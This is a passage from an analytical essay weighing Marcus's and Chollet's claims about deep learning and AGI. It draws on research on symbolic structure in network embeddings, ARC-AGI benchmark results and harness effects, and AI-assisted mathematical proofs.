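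In models simple enough to solve exactly, Farné and colleagues find that spare capacity makes it possible to learn a rule and also memorize facts that don't follow it. There is often a trade-off, because a penalty on large weights can help the model learn the rule but make it forget the facts. Deeper networks that learned their own internal representations largely avoided this trade-off in a version that used CIFAR-10 pictures. The existence of exceptions is therefore a weak reason to posit separate mechanisms for rules and exceptions. However, the new points come from the training distribution, so the work doesn't address Marcus's test with odd numbers, which fall outside it.

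### Symbols inside networks

A trained network might also contain something like symbols that nobody put there. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for them in networks' embeddings. The difficulty is order. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one list for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. A symbolic structure avoids this by tying each element, called a filler, to a position, called a role. McCoy and colleagues write this as

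$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the list of numbers for a filler and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the list for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. *W* stretches and rotates the result, and *b* shifts it. In the simplest case, where A = 1, C = 3, and the roles are "first" = (1, 0) and "second" = (0, 1), the string CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3).

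The researchers tested this equation by fitting it to a network's embeddings, replacing the embeddings with its output, and checking whether the network still gave the right answers. They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. After the substitution, a network that reversed lists still got at least 99.98% of test answers right in each of ten training runs. A version of the equation that recorded which letters were present but not their positions did badly. So did one that identified each position by its neighbouring letters, even though it had 729 roles to adjust, compared with 21 in the successful version. The good fit therefore isn't just a result of having enough adjustable numbers.

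They then gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The language tasks included turning active sentences into passive ones. They replaced the model's embeddings of the problem at every layer and left only those of the fixed instructions and formatting unchanged. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal level on all six tasks.

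Editing the embeddings gave more direct evidence that the model uses this structure. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, the researchers subtracted the equation's term for "3 in this position" and added the term for "8 in this position". This should change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked about 98% of the time. The researchers could also move a word, so that the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

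This evidence weakens some of Marcus's claims but not others. In 1998 he wrote that backpropagation "can never bootstrap its way into detecting correlations between variables", and that only a system with innate symbolic machinery could extend universal rules. The first claim now looks wrong, or at least much too strong, because these networks learned to bind fillers to roles with no such machinery built in. But his view that successful networks would turn out to implement symbols looks better than the eliminative view that symbols are dispensable. McCoy and colleagues take a position in between, that networks approximate symbol systems without quite becoming them. They point out that an edit to a true symbol system would work every time.

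Marcus also asked for operations over variables, which this evidence does not show. The equation describes how the network stores a problem, not how it computes the answer. Nor does the work show that networks handle new combinations. The researchers held back some pairs of fillers and roles when fitting the equation, and it usually predicted the missing ones well, but the networks had been trained without that restriction. McCoy and colleagues note that networks often do poorly on combinations they have not seen. For example, a network that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object. They suggest that training may produce tidy representations only for combinations that the network has seen. If so, a network could contain symbols of a kind and still fail Marcus's test.

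### Reliability on easy tasks

Current models also lack the reliability of a copy instruction, which works every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

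Some of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower score therefore doesn't show that rewording a question makes the models fail, though it does show that they lack the uniform reliability of a symbolic procedure. It also fits Marcus's older description of AI as "pointillistic", meaning that it works in many cases and fails unpredictably in similar ones. Such failures matter a great deal to someone who wants to automate a long series of steps.

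The results are weaker evidence about whether models learn rules. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A model that miscounts mugs may have learned the rule for counting but failed to detect one of the mugs. The questions are also not a fair sample of easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model in a trial group had got it wrong.

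They are weaker still as evidence about novelty. The questions are new, but counting objects and reading signs are familiar tasks, and nobody controlled how far the questions were from the models' training data. The best five models also got every family right at least once when given several tries, so they had the ability but applied it inconsistently. A model could therefore fail this exam by performing inconsistently on familiar tasks, and passing wouldn't require it to extend a rule to a case outside its training space.

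## What the ARC tests and AI's mathematical proofs show about AGI claims

Chollet and Marcus's predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) depend on how models cope with new skills, which tests of familiar skills can't establish. They argue that deep networks only interpolate between their training examples, while a general intelligence would have to handle situations that no set of examples covers, so larger networks and more data will not produce one. This argument depends on Chollet's sense of "interpolate". The convex-hull result of Balestriero and colleagues doesn't refute it, because that result holds even for a lookup table.

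### How the ARC tests work

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test the first premise. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new, so each puzzle in his test follows its own rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It then gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid.

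In the first example of one possible ARC puzzle, one large blue shape and two small red ones become a row of three blue cells. In the second, one large green shape and one small yellow one become two green cells. The test grid has a large grey shape and four small orange ones. The answer is five grey cells, because the rule is to draw one cell per shape in the colour of the largest. Solving this takes only the concepts of object, size and number, which children have by about the age of four. Blending the two example answers would not produce the right one. A network could reach it by interpolation only if it had trained on many puzzles with similar rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, keeps the scored puzzles private to make such training harder.

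ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has the same format with harder puzzles. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle, though the average person scores only 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025). ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without rules or a stated goal. Its score compares how many actions a system takes with how many first-time human players took, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

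| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, early version | 75.7% (87.5% with far more computing) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Contest winner | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
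| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

Contest entries run offline on a tight budget, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models. The 2025 winner spent about $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% target in this year's contest and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

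### Same model, different software

The two scores for each Astra model differ because of the harness, the software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses it when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports adapted scores between 98.4% and 99.9% from medium to maximum reasoning effort. On the standard harness, scores range from 38.6% to 62.7%. So GPT-6 Astra could learn the games, and much of what the standard harness measures is how well it recovers its earlier reasoning from its notes.

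The standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it with 81.2%. But the adapted harness is closer to the conditions people play under, because a person playing a game remembers the reasoning behind the last move.

Earlier models showed even larger effects. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as an executable program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.33% to 95.35% on the public games, with no change to its weights. Part of the gain came from rerunning games that went badly and keeping the better score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a simpler change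 that keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. With this change, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

These results show that at least some of the failure behind the launch scores of below 1% came from the set-up, so those scores don't prove that models couldn't learn unfamiliar games. The harness of Zeng and colleagues supplies a human-written strategy of forming and testing hypotheses, but not the rules of any game. GPT-6 Astra later behaved in much the same way without being made to. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with logical rules for how each game worked and an invented shorthand for tracking its state and planning moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

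### Three readings of the scores

Systems built on deep networks now solve puzzles designed to defeat interpolation, and this could be interpreted in three ways. The interpolation thesis may be false. It may still hold for a network that answers directly, with the success coming from test-time adaptation, the work a system does while solving the task. Or training may now cover such puzzles so densely that solving them has become interpolation.

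Chollet took the second view of o3's breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1. In ARC Prize's December 2024 announcement, he described o3 as searching through possible chains of thought for one that solves the puzzle, with the network guiding the search. Earlier scores supported his view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, although models had grown enormously in between. o3, which reasoned at length, scored about 70 points higher. Chollet and colleagues now describe a chain of thought as a natural-language program that the system assembles for the task at hand.

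There is also evidence for the third reading. OpenAI had trained that early o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set, or about 300 puzzles. Chollet and colleagues suspected something similar of later models after they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test software presents the puzzles as grids of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour scheme. They concluded that ARC data were well represented in its training, though they couldn't tell how much this had helped. They also concluded that a private test set offers limited protection when its puzzles resemble the public ones. The problem isn't limited to commercial models, because the winning entry of 2025 relied heavily on artificial puzzles generated for training.

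The length of a model's reasoning is another clue to how it solved a puzzle. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed only 96 tokens (the word fragments models read and write), while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. A model that solves a puzzle in a few lines has done little searching. It may have recognized the pattern, but its reasoning could also be short because the puzzle was easy.

However, dense coverage can't be the whole explanation. CompressARC, built by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle's examples, so it can't be interpolating between other puzzles. With 76,000 weights, it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Liao and Gu did build some useful assumptions about grids into the network. Its results are good evidence that gradient descent can find new rules at test time, although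 it scores far below current models.

Two experiments would help distinguish between the readings. The first is to give a current model new puzzles and make it answer at once, without written reasoning. High scores would count against the second reading, and low ones would support it. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* already lists models that answer in a single shot separately from those that reason. The second experiment is to test models on a new kind of task before developers can train on anything like it. ARC-AGI-3 came close to this in March 2026, when scores collapsed, but the harness results show that the collapse exaggerated the models' weakness. By September, developers had had the public games for six months. According to ARC Prize (2026), a hidden set of games prevents memorization, but practice on the public ones could still teach a model what such games are like.

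The second reading best explains the evidence so far, though the third also helps. The second explains why reasoning models improved so suddenly after years of slow progress, and why preserving a model's reasoning between moves makes such a difference.

### Can the thesis still fail?

The second reading makes the thesis unfalsifiable if every success on a new task counts as test-time adaptation and test-time adaptation never counts against the thesis. Chollet can avoid this by committing to the narrower, testable claim that one pass through a trained network fails on new rules. His exception for test-time adaptation also predates o3's success, since in 2017 he was already recommending that researchers combine networks with program search.

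But the narrower claim gives much less support to the argument about AGI. GPT-6 Astra's weights don't change while it plays. It adapts by running the same network repeatedly and reading its own notes, and its ability to do this well comes from training. The claim that scaling networks will not give AGI is therefore well supported if scaling means building larger networks that answer at once. But if scaling includes training networks to reason for longer, as the companies have been doing, the ARC record is evidence against the claim.

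Chollet's own test for AGI doesn't depend on how a system works. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. By this standard, the gap between people and AI has narrowed a great deal. A model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 eight months after its release. Models still make mistakes on some easy tasks, such as the picture questions in the exam by Kelly and colleagues, but the best models get nearly all of those right on a single try.

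ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. The first scores should be informative, for the reason given above. But most people don't find invention easy, and a test that ordinary people fail wouldn't show that AI falls short of them. ARC Prize will have to find tasks that require new ideas but that ordinary people can still solve.

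### Chollet's forecasts from 2017

In *The limitations of deep learning*, Chollet argued that because a network is a continuous mapping, nobody could train a deep learning model to produce code from a description of a piece of software, even with millions of examples. More generally, he claimed that programming, the scientific method and long-term planning were out of reach for deep learning models, no matter how much data they had.

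The forecast about programming failed first. Language models were writing short working functions from a description by 2021, before anyone had trained them to reason at length, so the forecast was at least partly wrong even on the second reading. Chollet and colleagues themselves report that AI reasoning systems got a perfect result at the 2025 ICPC, a programming contest for university teams.

The verdict on the scientific method depends more on what counts as a deep learning model. To learn an ARC-AGI-3 game, a system has to form a hypothesis about hidden rules, choose an action that tests it and revise it when the result is unexpected. GPT-6 Astra does this well and also plans ahead. The games are tiny and respond immediately, so they leave out most of what makes laboratory science slow. Still, the original forecast was that no amount of data would be enough, and it made no exception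 for a network that runs in a loop.

### Mathematical proofs as a second test

Open problems are in one way a better test of novelty than puzzles, because no training set can contain their answers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, counts 372 papers in the release. He knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but credits them with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could apply elsewhere.

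Marcus responded the next day in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), objecting that OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate. He wrote that the work could be a real step towards AGI, or it could be a clever use of artificial training data and Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, "with no generality whatsoever". His complaint about the failure rate is reasonable, since 372 successes in 400 attempts would show a much more reliable system than 372 in 400,000. But even if the success rate was low, the proofs would still be new. The system would have found them through a lot of search, which is the second reading again.

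The next landmark was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and announced the proof on November 20. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

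Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but denied that it was a sign of AGI. A brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. The work also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics that people had built up over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. He likened the proof to the 1997 chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which was won by brute force and led to little else. He added that the proof was inelegant, at 250,000 pages, and had taught mathematicians no general lessons so far. Within days a version of 76,000 lines had appeared, less than half a percent of the original length.

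Another result is harder to credit to human guidance. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Better methods take fewer, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* greater than 0. In *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

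This weakens Marcus's first objection considerably. Perhaps the Riemann proof did need Alpöge, though he says Claude far outpaced him near the end, but AI can make a major discovery without such a guide. The direction of the result also matters, because researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a working assumption for years, and a model that merely reproduced the consensus of its training data would have assumed it too. People make many of their discoveries by recombining known techniques, so if the algorithm does the same and that counts as interpolation, interpolation doesn't prevent discovery.

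The objection about checkable domains is stronger. It also fits what Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026, before any of these proofs. They said AI could reliably automate a field if the model's training covered the relevant knowledge and the task gave verifiable feedback. Mathematics meets both conditions better than almost any other field. They also called machines capable of efficient adaptation and "paradigm-shifting innovation" science fiction. That now looks much too confident, though one could still argue that current systems don't adapt efficiently.

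Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, draws the opposite lesson from the Riemann proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as expecting the methods to generalize to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. He and Marcus both expect progress where a machine can check the answer, but they differ over how much of the world that covers. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it covers more than Marcus thinks, because models learned the games by trial and error, without Lean or a library of checked facts. But players still find out promptly when they have completed a level. A doctor choosing a treatment may wait years to find out whether it was right, and can't try the alternatives on the same patient.

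### Marcus and the outlier problem

Marcus makes his broadest claim about AGI in an older post, *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*. He argues that machine learning is bad at outliers, cases far enough from the training examples, and that nobody who understands this can think AGI is close until someone finds a general solution. One of his examples is a driverless car that crashed into an overturned double trailer. The system had not trained on pictures of trailers in that position, but a person would have seen that something big was in the road. Another is long multiplication, where language models make mistakes that calculators don't. He traces both failures to the same weakness he found in his small networks in the 1990s.

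The best answer is that a system can handle outliers if it has a general way to work out what to do with unfamiliar cases, even if its network doesn't get every one right at first sight. A model that can write and run a program can multiply numbers of any length, however few examples it trained on. ARC-AGI-3 consists of deliberate outliers, and GPT-6 Astra handles them by building a model of each game as it plays. People are imperfect at this too, averaging 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Marcus could fairly reply that written rules, programs and Lean proofs are all symbols, so these systems succeed by doing what he has recommended for decades. That would vindicate his view of how minds work but remove his main reason for thinking that AGI is far off.

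The part of his argument that still stands is about time and attention. Test-time adaptation works when the system detects that its situation is unfamiliar, has time to work out a response, and can safely make some wrong guesses. The car approaching the trailer had a few seconds at most, and its software apparently didn't detect that the situation was unfamiliar.
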